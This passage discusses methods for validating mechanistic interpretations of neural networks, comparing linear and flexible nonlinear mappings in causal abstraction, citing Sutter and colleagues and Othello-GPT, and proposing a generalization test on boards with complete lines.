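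Flexible mappings also hid useful differences between layers. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, a linear mapping did much worse in the third layer than in the first, while the nonlinear one was nearly perfect in all three.

Sutter and colleagues partly answer their own objection. Their proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When they trained the flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Wu and colleagues' untrained network also failed when the prompts changed. A good score on new types of input is therefore much better evidence for a proposed rule than a good score on more examples of the same type.

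Restricting the mappings to linear ones is reasonable if there is independent reason to expect linear storage, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this preference. In Othello-GPT, the vector edits give such a reason for single squares, but they don't show whether "the left line is complete" is also stored linearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation but says it must be combined with other theory.

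For the two lines from E3, a demanding test would train the mapping only on boards with at most one complete line, then try it on boards with two. "Down" and "down only" always have the same value on the training boards, so the search would not favour either rule. Swaps with two complete lines would then show how the network handles a combination that was not used to choose the directions.
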